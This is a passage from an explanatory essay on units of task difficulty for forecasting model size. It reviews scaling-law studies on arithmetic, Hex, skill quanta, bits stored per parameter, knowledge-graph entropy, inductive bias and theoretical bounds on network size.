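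A more basic objection is that the 2.9 trillion figure is the size needed for a model that works in prose, without tools, after one particular kind of training. It is not a property of the sum itself, just as the 57 parameters of Zarechnev's network are not a property of ten-digit addition. A pocket calculator adds 500 numbers with no parameters, and a model that can use one only has to copy the list correctly. Even without a calculator, the procedure is to keep a running total and add one number at a time.

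Laber and colleagues point out that DeepSeek built the four smaller models on Qwen networks and the 70-billion-parameter model on a Llama network, which divides text into tokens differently. The forecast extends from that largest model. Some of the growth in ν could reflect the change of base network, or how well each network imitated R1. Laber and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for other model families or tasks.

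Within those limits, the forecast is modest, especially compared with the 2021 forecast for MATH. The fit covers a 47-fold range of model sizes, and the forecast extends to 41 times the size of the largest model.

### The size of a Hex board

To find out whether a count predicts what longer problems require, researchers have to fit it on short problems and test it on longer ones. Jones (2021) did this for Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. A larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules.

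Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself, aided by a search through possible moves. He saved 2,800 versions during training and played them all against each other. He used the results to give each version an Elo rating, the scale used in chess. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. An existing program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at an Elo of zero on every board, a fixed reference point that few difficulty studies have.

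For the best network at each level of training compute, F, on a board with sides of length b, the fit was

Elo = 510 × log10 F − 430 × b − 4,400

between the level of random play and the ceiling at zero. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Setting Elo to zero gives the compute for perfect play, which is about 7 × 10^12 operations on a 5×5 board and 1.6 × 10^16 on a 9×9 board. Each extra row and column multiplies the requirement by seven.

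The lower end of the curve is less certain. Jones reports that the compute needed to do better than random play rises fourfold with each step in board size, but the constants in his paper give an increase of about twofold.

Jones then fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and accurately predicted the results on larger ones. The error shrank exponentially as he added more small boards to the fit. He found no jumps in performance at any board size or level of compute, though he had wondered whether a network might suddenly grasp a key idea. Extending the fit to an 11×11 board gives about 8 × 10^17 operations for perfect play, but MoHex could not confirm that a network had reached that level of play.

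Board size in Hex thus meets two of the requirements for a unit of difficulty, because it is known in advance and has equal steps. But the rules don't show that side length is the right measure of board size. The number of cells is just as natural a measure, though it wouldn't have equal steps, and only checking the fit to the data could show which measure worked.

This result is about compute, though, and is less informative about the number of parameters. A network with 500,000 parameters was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a network also needed only about a fifteenth as much search during play to reach the same rating. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work by Neumann and Gros, who found similar compute curves in Connect Four and Pentago and also found that playing strength grew as a power of network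 size. So the pattern isn't unique to Hex, but Jones acknowledged that simple rules might explain its smoothness.

Every network in these experiments also trained on the game it played. General-purpose models rarely train specifically on the task being forecast, so a forecaster would have to assume that they get as much practice on the longer problem, relative to its difficulty, as they did on the shorter ones.

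### The fewest possible steps

Numbers in a list and rows on a board are both stand-ins for work. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tried to define the work directly. They define the complexity of a question, κ, as the smallest number of elementary steps in any valid solution, where a step is one move of a fixed Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. From this they propose two laws for an ideal reasoning model. The length of its reasoning should be proportional to κ, and its accuracy should follow

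accuracy = e^(−λκ)

where λ depends on the model. The second law is the independent-step formula again, with λ in place of 1/ν.

Unlike a count of digits, the definition covers every kind of question, but it is almost impossible to use. Finding a solution with 1,000 steps shows only that κ is at most 1,000, and proving that no shorter solution exists requires searching an enormous number of alternatives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and test two consequences of the laws that can be checked without knowing κ.

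More complex questions should therefore take more reasoning and have lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and programming, each with 30 versions. Version 1 applies an operation (such as updating a matrix) once, and version 30 applies it 30 times. They tested ten reasoning models with 1.5 to 80 billion parameters and averaged the results over the questions. The rank correlation between version number and reasoning length was between 0.88 and 0.995, and the correlation with the logarithm of accuracy was between −0.87 and −0.98. The weakest model was an exception on the language questions, where its reasoning tended to get shorter as the versions got harder.

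We can learn little about the shape of the curve from these high correlations, because a rank correlation depends only on order. Accuracy that fell in a straight line or dropped suddenly would give as high a correlation as accuracy that fell exponentially.

The other consequence tests the spacing. If a model answers one question correctly 80% of the time and an unrelated one 70% of the time, it should get both right 56% of the time, because their steps add up. Zhang and colleagues joined 250 pairs of problems from different branches of mathematics and compared the logarithm of accuracy on each pair with the sum of the logarithms for its two problems. The typical discrepancy ranged from 69% to 237% of the predicted value. Reasoning length did better, but its discrepancy was still 32% to 53%.

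Some of that failure may be noise. Zhang and colleagues took eight answers per question, and a model that is right 90% of the time will often score seven or eight out of eight. The difference between those two scores is larger than the effect of the 10% error rate. The discrepancies in reasoning length are harder to explain as noise.

Zhang and colleagues trained the smallest model on about 3,900 examples, chosen so that the reasoning for a joined pair of questions was about as long as the reasoning for the two questions added together. This reduced the discrepancy in accuracy from 237% to 69%. Whether steps add up therefore depends partly on how a model has learned to reason, even though κ is defined as a property of the question alone.

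A related theory drops the assumption that one mistake makes the whole task fail. In *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models*, Ellis-Mohr, Hartman and Varshney (2026) describe a task by the number of skills it needs in sequence, m, and how hard those skills are, l. A model that generates enough text for T attempts completes the task if at least m attempts succeed, each with probability p. If a task needs ten skills and p is 80%, the model has an 11% chance of completing it with ten attempts, 94% with 15 and over 99.9% with 20.

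Ellis-Mohr and colleagues connect p to model size through the loss:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(l − L(N))))

L(N) is the loss of a model with N parameters trained on an efficient amount of text, b sets how sharply success changes with loss, and a lower l means a harder skill. Because loss cannot fall below a certain limit, p has a maximum. For a skill whose l equals that limit, no model, however large, has more than a 50% chance of success per attempt. Forecasters want a full rule like this for getting from a task to a model size, but Ellis-Mohr and colleagues used it only in simulations of how to share requests among models. A forecaster would still need to measure m, l and b for a real task.

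### Skills in order of frequency

Counting skills is attractive because very different tasks might use the same ones. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known theory of this kind. It proposes that a network's knowledge is made up of separate facts and skills, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and an efficiently trained network learns the most useful first.

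Suppose that the k-th most useful piece matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(1+α). A network that has learned the first n pieces still makes avoidable errors on the rest, and adding up their shares gives

loss = a + constant × n^−α

where a is the loss that remains when everything has been learned. If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, C, then a network of size N holds about N/C pieces, and its avoidable loss falls as N^−α. The smooth scaling law would then be the sum of a great many small jumps.

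Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. For each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 binary digits contained an even or odd number of ones. Average loss fell smoothly as networks grew, but each subtask had a rough network size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. That size was smaller for the more common subtasks.

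In this theory, a piece's rarity determines its difficulty. The k-th piece needs a model of size C × k, which is proportional to the piece's frequency raised to the power −1/(1+α). Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for Pythia language models, so a piece that is useful a tenth as often would need a model 8.4 times as large. A piece useful once in a billion predictions would need a model about 590 times as large as a piece useful once in a million.

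This also suggests why extra mathematical text helped Minerva so much more than extra size helped PaLM. If models learn skills in order of how often those skills appear in the training text, then changing the text changes the order. But a forecaster who accepts this explanation must also accept that a task's difficulty depends on the developer's choice of training data.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. The value of 0.083 comes from six Pythia models, and a seventh, the largest, didn't fit the trend. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across model sizes. On some tokens it fell at a single size, as the theory predicts for tokens that depend on one skill. On most it fell at several sizes, which suggests that most tokens depend on several skills. When they grouped tokens automatically into apparent skills, they found only tentative evidence that the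 frequencies of these skills matched the scaling law.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. It proposes alternatives, including one in which skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes, so the model finishes learning the tenth after ten times as long as the first, however rare the tenth is. In that version, adding training steps is as effective as increasing model size, which agrees better with published results. Like the original, it has the flaw of implying that larger models would not improve at all if the second skill is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on.

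The more serious problem for forecasting is that the theory assigns every skill the same number of parameters. A complicated skill that comes up daily therefore counts as easier than a simple fact that comes up once a year. Most abilities people want to forecast are rare in existing text and probably also complicated, but the theory accounts only for their rarity.

### How many skills can a model combine?

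A task's difficulty might depend on how many skills it needs at once, rather than on any single skill. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) model each passage of text as the result of picking several skills at random and writing something that takes all of them to understand. They measure understanding with multiple-choice questions. In one classic example, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the question is who feared violence.

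Arora and Goyal take the scaling law as given and focus on the avoidable part of the loss (L − E in the loss formula). With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, making both the model and its training text ten times larger roughly halves this part. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's error rate on their comprehension questions closely follows the avoidable loss. They then prove that competence on combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence on single skills.

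A simplified version shows why. If a model misapplies each skill independently with a small probability ε, it combines k skills correctly with a probability of about e^(−kε). Halving ε therefore lets the model combine twice as many skills at the same success rate. By this estimate, each tenfold increase in both model size and training text doubles the number of skills a model can combine, so going from two skills to eight takes a model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text.

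The claim matters because training data cannot contain every combination of skills. Ten thousand skills can form about 400 trillion sets of four, so a model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways that were absent from its training data.

Later in 2023, Arora and other colleagues published Skill-Mix, a test of this. The tester draws k skills at random from a list, adds a random topic, and asks a model to write a few sentences on the topic that use all k skills. A list of 100 skills gives about 75 million sets of five, so a model can't rely on its training text containing an example of the set it is given. Other language models grade most of the answers. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which the researchers took as a sign that it was doing more than repeating its training text.

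Skill-Mix supports the idea that models combine skills in new ways, but it doesn't establish how fast k, the number of skills a model can combine, grows with model size. Testing whether k doubles with each tenfold increase in size would require scores from models of known size trained the same way, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. The score also depends on the grader and on how naturally the listed skills fit into a few sentences. Irony and metaphor are probably easier to combine than two skills that rarely appear together.

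The theory has its own gaps. Nobody can measure avoidable loss from text alone, because that requires knowing how unpredictable human writing is. The result is also an average over passages like those in the training data. Arora and Goyal observe that the tasks current models fail tend to look very different from ordinary text, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases that most interest forecasters.

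Researchers also don't agree on what counts as one skill. Arora and Goyal don't list skills, because their mathematics works without a list. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) builds advanced skills out of concepts and simpler skills, and treats a task as solved once the model has linked all the skills the task needs. In that scheme, long multiplication could be one advanced skill or a dozen basic ones. Finding k for an unfamiliar task therefore requires deciding where one skill ends and the next begins. By the doubling rule, counting eight skills instead of four raises the estimated model size tenfold.

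### No exchange rate between kinds of task

All of these units can rank problems of one kind by difficulty. A sum of 200 numbers is harder than a sum of 100, and an 8×8 Hex board is harder than a 7×7 board. For Hex, and perhaps for addition, there is also a usable rule for how much more model size or compute a harder problem needs. But the rule for one kind of problem doesn't apply to another, and nobody could have worked it out from the count alone. Doubling the length of a sum takes a model 2.7 times larger, while doubling the side of a Hex board from 4 to 8 takes about 2,400 times as much training compute.

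A constant exchange rate between tasks could fix this, with adding one number equivalent to so many moves or so many brackets, but in the results of Laber and colleagues the rate varies from model to model. The same five models did all four tasks, and addition and index are the fairest pair to compare because the same version of the fit was best for both. For the 14-billion-parameter model, ν was 131 on addition and 615 on index, so one number to add was equivalent to 4.7 places in a list. For the 32-billion-parameter model, ν was 212 on addition and 287 on index, a rate of 1.4. The rate was 2.8 for the smallest model and 1.9 for the largest, and it did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

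The conversion rate between tasks changes even more for brackets. With the better fit for each task, one bracket was about as hard as one number in a sum for the smallest model and as hard as eleven numbers for the largest. A forecaster who set the rate on the smallest model, then used the largest model's results on sums to predict its performance on brackets, would have expected it to handle strings eleven times too long.

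## Can difficulty be counted in bits of information?

Digits, board sizes and skills have no fixed conversion between them, but bits might work as a common unit because they measure information of any kind. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of M equally likely options takes log2 M bits, so a birthday contains about 8.5 bits and a four-digit PIN about 13.3. A forecaster who knew how many bits a task requires and how many bits each parameter can hold could divide the first number by the second to get the model size.

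A model's loss can be expressed in bits. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/8, anyone who has the model needs 3 more bits to identify that token. Dividing a loss in natural logarithms by 0.693 converts it to bits, so a loss of 2 is about 2.9 bits per token. Software can use the model's predictions to compress a text to almost exactly the sum of the bits for its tokens, which is the text's description length under that model.

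### The shortest possible description

A different model or compression program would give a different description length. In the 1960s the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov removed most of this dependence by measuring the length of the shortest program that produces an object and then stops. This length is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. A million zeros have a low complexity, because "print zero a million times" is a short program. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of flips. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most the length of a translator between the two languages.

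No program can calculate this complexity for every object. If one could, a second program could use it to check all strings in order of length and print the first with a complexity above one million bits. The second program would need only the first program, a loop and the number one million, which might take 10,000 bits in all, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. If the first program were very long, a larger target than one million would give the same contradiction. Running every short program to see what it prints doesn't work either, because some never stop and no general test can distinguish those from slow ones. Any compression program gives an upper limit on the complexity, but nobody can be sure how far below it the true value lies.

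Even a computable version would ignore how much computation a task takes. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game is short, so chess counts as simpler than a telephone directory, even though no computer could finish running the program. Bits should therefore work best as a unit of difficulty for tasks that consist mostly of remembering.

### How many bits a parameter holds

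Researchers measure how much a network can memorize by training it on randomly generated facts, because they then know exactly how much information there is to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 10 million imaginary people. For each person they drew a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun from fixed lists. There are about 2.1 × 10^14 combinations, so each person has 47.6 bits of facts in addition to the name.

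In "Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws", Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch, until each network had been shown every fact 1,000 times in varied wording. They calculated how much a network had learned from its total loss on the names and facts, ignoring the surrounding sentences. The best networks stored just over 2 bits per parameter regardless of depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. When the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the networks learned it almost perfectly.

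Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used meaningless strings of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 11 bits and each string held 704. For each network, they increased the number of strings until the total number of bits stored stopped rising. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter, and they give the rounded figure as 3.6. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra precision held no extra information.

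The higher estimate may partly reflect longer training. A network with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 strings. On a dataset of that size, Morris and colleagues' training schedule would show the network each string more than 50,000 times. They describe their figures as lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best parameters.

Other set-ups give lower values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels, in which capacity grew by only 0.78 bits per added parameter. In all three studies, capacity grew almost linearly with model size, but the slopes differ more than fourfold.

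### From a number of facts to a parameter count

Suppose a model must memorise the details of 10 million people like those Allen-Zhu and Li invented. They drew names from a pool of 160 million, so specifying which names are in use takes about log2(160/10), or 4, bits per person. Adding the 47.6 bits of facts about each person gives 51.6 bits per person, or 516 million bits in total. At a safe 1.8 bits per parameter, the model needs about 290 million parameters.

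The answer depends heavily on the training text. The table applies Allen-Zhu and Li's results for less favourable conditions to the same 10 million people. In the last two rows, the text contains seven worthless tokens for each useful one.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Network meets each fact 1,000 times | 1.8 | 290 million |
| Network meets each fact 100 times | 1 | 520 million |
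| 100 times, mixed with worthless text | 0.05 | 10 billion |
| Same mixture, with a marker before useful passages | 0.5 | 1 billion |

The marker can be as simple as the name of a reliable website at the start of each passage. Adding it cuts the needed model size tenfold, even though the facts are the same.

The bit meets most of a forecaster's needs as a unit of difficulty for memorised facts. Bits can be counted before any model is tested on the task, their steps are equal, and they put passport numbers and birthplaces on one scale. For 8 billion people with the same 51.6 bits each, the forecast would be 230 billion parameters, although that is about 460 times the size of the largest network used to derive the figure of 1.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would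 take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. It also applies the relation in reverse, using the facts a model has memorised to estimate its size when the developer keeps that secret.

Real facts are harder to count because they are not independent. Someone born in Lyon probably attended a French university, so a model that has learned this pattern needs fewer bits to store the person's education. An exact count would require the shortest description of all the facts together, which nobody can compute. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, and that 7 billion parameters could therefore hold it. They have an estimate of the number of words (20.5 billion) but no comparable measurement of the bits.

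### Reasoning over a graph of facts

Most forecasts concern tasks in which a model has to work something out. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how many parameters a simple kind of reasoning takes. They used knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts that each link two entities through a relation, such as (Washington DC, is the capital of, USA).

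Wang and colleagues built artificial graphs from random rules, such as "if A borders B and B is in C, then A is in C". A program added entities one at a time, linking them mostly to entities that already had many links, and then added facts that followed from the rules. They held back 1,000 facts that a reader could deduce from the rest and trained models from scratch on the remainder. Every entity and relation had a random number for a name, so the models could not guess from the wording. In the test, a model saw an entity and a relation and had to choose the matching entity from ten options, without writing out any reasoning.

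After long training, the loss on the held-back facts was U-shaped. It fell as models got larger and then rose again, because the largest models fitted the training facts too closely. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded the lowest test loss that each model reached at any point in training. They defined the smallest sufficient size as

N* = the smallest N for which lowest loss at size N ≤ lowest loss at any size + ε

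where ε is a small tolerance. This is a form of trainable size, but with a moving target. A forecaster normally chooses a success rate first, whereas here the graph determines how well any model can do. In one set of experiments with few rules and relations, adding entities increased the sufficient size while accuracy generally got worse. The definition identifies the point at which more parameters stop helping, which may come well before a model is good at the task.

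### Graph search entropy

To predict this size from the graph alone, Wang and colleagues imagine someone wandering from entity to entity along the links and ask how unpredictable each step is. Their measure, graph search entropy, is

H(G) = N_e × (log λ + H_r)

N_e is the number of entities. The term log λ is the unpredictability of the next entity on the least predictable walk possible, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities link to which. When every entity has the same number of outgoing links, λ is simply that number. H_r is the unpredictability of the relation the walker follows:

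H_r = −Σ_i ρ_i Σ_j S_ij log S_ij

Here ρ_i is the share of time the walker spends at entity i, and S_ij is the probability of leaving it by relation j.

Take five people, each linked to the other four. Each person knows two of the others, teaches one and employs one. Every person has four links, so λ = 4 and log2 λ = 2 bits. The walker leaves by "knows" half the time and by "teaches" and "employs" a quarter of the time each, which gives H_r = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The total is 5 × (2 + 1.5) = 17.5 bits. (The logarithms have base 2 because Wang and colleagues report their results in bits.)

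The formula counts some information twice. In this graph, knowing who comes next also reveals the relation, so each step contains 2 bits of information, but the formula gives 3.5. Graph search entropy is better seen as an index of complexity than as an amount of information.

Across the artificial graphs, the smallest sufficient model size rose roughly in a straight line with graph search entropy. The line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), and its slope was about 124 parameters per bit. Adding five more people to the example, with the same pattern of links, would add 17.5 bits, or about 2,170 parameters. The slope gives only this increase, and the total needed for the original graph also depends on where the line starts.

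Wang and colleagues then checked the line against FB15K-237, a graph of 310,116 real facts about 14,505 entities. The predicted size was very close to the observed one. A real graph is a better test than another artificial one, but this is one case, and the entities still had random numbers for names.

The experiments also didn't test long deductions, which most people would associate with hard reasoning. Every rule chained together two to four facts, so the results don't show how many more parameters a longer deduction would take. Varying the number of rules from 5 to 50 had little effect on the sufficient model size. The measure mainly tracks how large and interconnected the graph is.

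### Why 2 bits and 0.008 bits are different units

A slope of 124 parameters per bit equals 0.008 bits per parameter, about 250 times less than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for storage. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations: reasoning is harder than remembering, and the two studies calculate entropy differently. The second probably accounts for most of the gap.

A graph's search entropy can be much smaller than the number of bits needed to write the graph down. Suppose that 10,000 entities each have ten links, using ten different relations out of a possible 100. Wang and colleagues used these totals in several experiments, although their graphs were less even. The graph search entropy is 10,000 × (log2 10 + log2 10), or about 66,000 bits. Writing the graph down takes 133 bits per entity to identify the ten linked entities and 44 to specify the relations, for a total of 1.77 million bits,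 about 27 times the graph search entropy.

Training time accounts for another part of the gap. Wang and colleagues trained most models for 10,000 steps of 1,024 facts, so with 100,000 facts a model saw each one about 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored half as much after 100 exposures as after 1,000. Dividing 250 by 27 and then by 2 leaves a factor of about five to be explained by reasoning and every other difference between the studies.

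This split is rough, and neither team calculated it. Many facts in Wang and colleagues' graphs followed from others, so an efficient description would take fewer than 1.77 million bits, and reasoning would have to explain more of the gap. The calculation also assumes the fitted line starts at zero. Even so, a forecaster who took a task's bits from one study and the bits per parameter from the other could be wrong by a factor of 27 from that mismatch alone.

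### Could the law size a real language model?

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could extract a knowledge graph from their training text, calculate its entropy and use a similar law to choose a model size. For example, a hypothetical graph with 100 million entities and 10 bits per entity has an entropy of 1 billion bits, so at 124 parameters per bit it would need a model with about 124 billion parameters. That forecast would extrapolate the line to a graph about 7,000 times as large as FB15K-237.

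Natural language would also break the assumptions behind the line. When names are random numbers, a model has to learn about each entity separately, whereas real names and descriptions let it apply what it knows about one company or city to another. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes their figure an upper limit for natural language. But when they rewrote FB15K-237 as English sentences, the relation between size and test loss became noisier, so even the smallest sufficient size was harder to identify.

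The ban on written reasoning matters more, because a model that can write out a chain of thought can look up each link separately instead of deducing the answer silently. The number of parameters it needs could then be much closer to the storage figure. Since current models routinely write out their reasoning, a law for silent reasoning would probably overestimate the size they need.

The extraction step adds uncertainty. If the software treats "IBM" and "International Business Machines" as two entities, the entity count N_e goes up, and so does the forecast. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their results do not apply directly to training on large collections of text.

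### The information a learner must bring

Another approach counts the bits that the training data leave out. Many rules can fit the same examples, and most of them fail on new cases. A learner therefore needs some built-in preference for the right kind of rule, which researchers call an inductive bias. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, define a task's inductive bias complexity as

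I = −log P(the rule works on new cases, given that it fits the training data)

If one in 1,024 of the rules that fit the examples also works on new cases, the designer has to supply 10 bits.

Boopathy and colleagues estimated the difficulty of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at about 10^41 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that would require 5 × 10^40 parameters, yet networks with tens of millions of parameters classify these photographs well. The estimate is so high because the researchers started from an enormous set of possible rules, limited only in how sharply the answer may change as the image changes. They note that their results far exceed practical model sizes and say they did not design the measure to be precise.

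Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, estimated the quantity again for two narrower sets of rules. One contained the rules available to a kernel method, an older technique that judges new cases by their similarity to known ones. The other contained the rules that a particular neural network can learn. All figures are in bits:

| Task | 2023 upper bound | Kernel method | Neural network |
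|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 4.4 × 10^9 | 29 | 1 |
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 × 10^16 | 2,568 | 38 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.4 × 10^32 | 2,670 | 327 |
| Learning new characters from one example (Omniglot) | 1.8 × 10^145 | 2,857 | 1,926 |

The tasks are in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them differ. Omniglot requires 1.1 times as many bits as MNIST with the kernel method and 51 times as many with the neural network. The figures are lower than those from 2023 partly because a direct estimate replaced an upper bound. The remaining differences come from the choice of rules to consider, so the number of bits depends on both the task and the type of learner.

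The newer figures also depend on extrapolation. A value of 327 bits means that one trained network in 2^327 would reach the target error. That is too rare to observe, so Boopathy and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors of the networks they had trained and extended it. The figures also count the guidance a learner needs, not parameters, and a better network design can supply some of that guidance without being larger.

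### Compressible text, and the split between knowledge and reasoning

A forecaster can quickly measure the complexity of training text by compressing it. In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) generated text from six artificial grammars and compressed it with gzip, a standard file-compression program. The compressed files ranged from 11% to 61% of their original size. He then trained models with about 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters and fitted the loss formula separately to different grammars.

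As text became harder to compress, the best use of compute shifted from more parameters toward more training data. By Pandey's fitted exponents, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 3.6 times larger for the most compressible text but only 1.6 times larger for the least compressible. More bits per token can therefore mean a smaller model for a given compute budget, the opposite of what happens with stored facts.

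The fits themselves are unreliable. E, the loss of an ideal predictor, cannot be negative, but it is negative in four of the five published fits, and in one it is −1,693. Gzip is also a crude measure of complexity. It cannot compress random noise, which no model can learn to predict, but it also compresses the digits of π very little, even though a short program can produce them. Two texts with the same compressed size could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for a model to learn.

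The best balance of model size and training data also depends on the skill. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues found which model size gave the lowest loss on each skill for a fixed amount of training compute. Factual questions benefited more from extra parameters, while code, their example of reasoning, benefited more from extra training text. Pandey's results seem to suggest the opposite for code, which compresses better than ordinary prose and so should benefit more from parameters. Both findings may hold, because Pandey varied the training text, while Roberts and colleagues varied the skill being tested.

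Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compared 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Size largely determined how well the models did on knowledge, while those trained to write long chains of thought gained most in areas such as mathematics and logic. A count of bits is therefore most useful for the part of a task that is recall. If a job required 100 billion bits of memorised facts, a model would need about 28 billion parameters even at Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits per parameter, unless it could look the facts up.

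## What do mathematical proofs say about the smallest network for a task?

Converting counts of steps or bits into a model size requires fitting a line to existing networks. For some precisely stated tasks, mathematicians have instead proved bounds on the size directly. A lower bound is a size below which no network can do the task, and an upper bound is a size at which some network can. Most of these proofs concern the size a network needs to represent a solution, not the size it needs to learn one through training.

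### The order of a pattern

The perceptron, an early kind of neural network, recognises patterns on a grid of points that are each on or off. It makes simple checks on the points, multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products and outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, defined the order of a pattern as the smallest k for which a perceptron can recognise it using checks that each use at most k points.

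Recognising a convex figure, one without dents or holes, has an order of at most 3 because the perceptron only has to check for two points that are on with a midpoint that is off. A larger grid requires more of these checks, but each still involves three points.

Parity, which is whether an odd number of the n points are on, has the highest order possible. Suppose every check looked at k points or fewer. Rearranging the points doesn't change the parity, so Minsky and Papert could average the weights until all checks of the same size had the same weight. The total is then a polynomial of degree at most k in m, the number of points that are on. As m rises from 0 to n, the right answer alternates between even and odd, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must equal n.

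If each check asks whether all the points in some group are on, parity requires a check for every possible group. For three points, the total is

x1 + x2 + x3 − 2(x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3) + 4x1x2x3

which equals 1 when an odd number of points are on and 0 otherwise. The weights double with each increase in group size. A grid of 20 points takes over a million checks, and the largest weight is over 500,000.

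This lower bound concerns what such a perceptron can represent, but it also affects learning. Perceptron training finds suitable weights whenever they exist, but Minsky and Papert calculated that learning the largest weight would take at least 2^n examples.

Another formula in the same paper computes parity with a much smaller network, so parity alone doesn't require the million checks. Unit 1 switches on when at least one point is on, unit 2 when at least two are, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. For 20 points, this takes 20 units and 441 parameters, counting every connection and threshold. Each unit takes all 20 points as input, so the order is still 20. The order alone therefore doesn't determine the parameter count, which also depends on the checks a network may use.

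A forecaster also can't work out the order of a combined task from the orders of its parts. Checking whether region A has more points switched on than region C has order 1, and so does checking whether region B has more than region C. But the order of checking whether both are true rises without limit as the regions grow. Bruce and Easdown (2009), in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, had to amend Minsky and Papert's proof of this type of result.

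### Smooth functions and the number of dimensions

Approximation theory gives a parameter count for any task that turns d input numbers into one output number. Suppose a network must be within ε of the right output everywhere, and that the output never changes faster than the input. One solution is to divide the inputs into cells of width ε and store one output for each cell, which takes about (1/ε)^d stored numbers. If the function is smoother, the network can store a short formula for each cell and make the cells wider. With smoothness s, roughly the number of times the function can be differentiated, the count becomes

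N ≈ constant × ε^(−d/s)

With an error of 0.1 and the constant set to 1, the formula gives:

| Input dimension d | Parameters if s = 1 | Parameters if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (a position on a map) | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 10^20 | 10^10 |
| 784 (the pixels of an MNIST digit) | 10^784 | 10^392 |

The last row is useless as a forecast, since networks with a few hundred thousand parameters recognise handwritten digits well. The formula allows for every possible arrangement of pixels, but almost none of them look like digits. Real digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke thickness. The intrinsic dimension of data is the number of independent ways in which they vary.

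Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved that for transformers d can be the intrinsic dimension of the data. With s = 1, some transformer of size N has a squared error of at most about N^(−2/d). They cite estimates of about 20 dimensions for collections of small photographs and portraits, and 40 for ImageNet. Halving this bound takes about 1,000 times as many parameters at 20 dimensions, and would take about 10^118 times as many at 784.

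This is an upper bound on the size needed to represent the task, so a smaller network might work. For learning, Havrilla and Liao proved that the squared error falls as n^(−2/(2+d)) with n training examples in d dimensions. Halving the error when d is 20 takes about 2,000 times as much data. But the proof assumes that training finds the best possible parameters, which real training may not do.

They tested the theory on language models. Nobody can measure the dimension of text directly, so they passed text through a trained model and measured the dimension of the vectors in its last layer. That dimension was mostly between 13 and 20. On three collections of text, the predicted exponent for training data was within 0.02 of the observed one. Even an error that small matters to a forecaster, because halving the loss takes about 320 times as much data if the exponent is 0.12 but about 140 times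 as much if it is 0.14.

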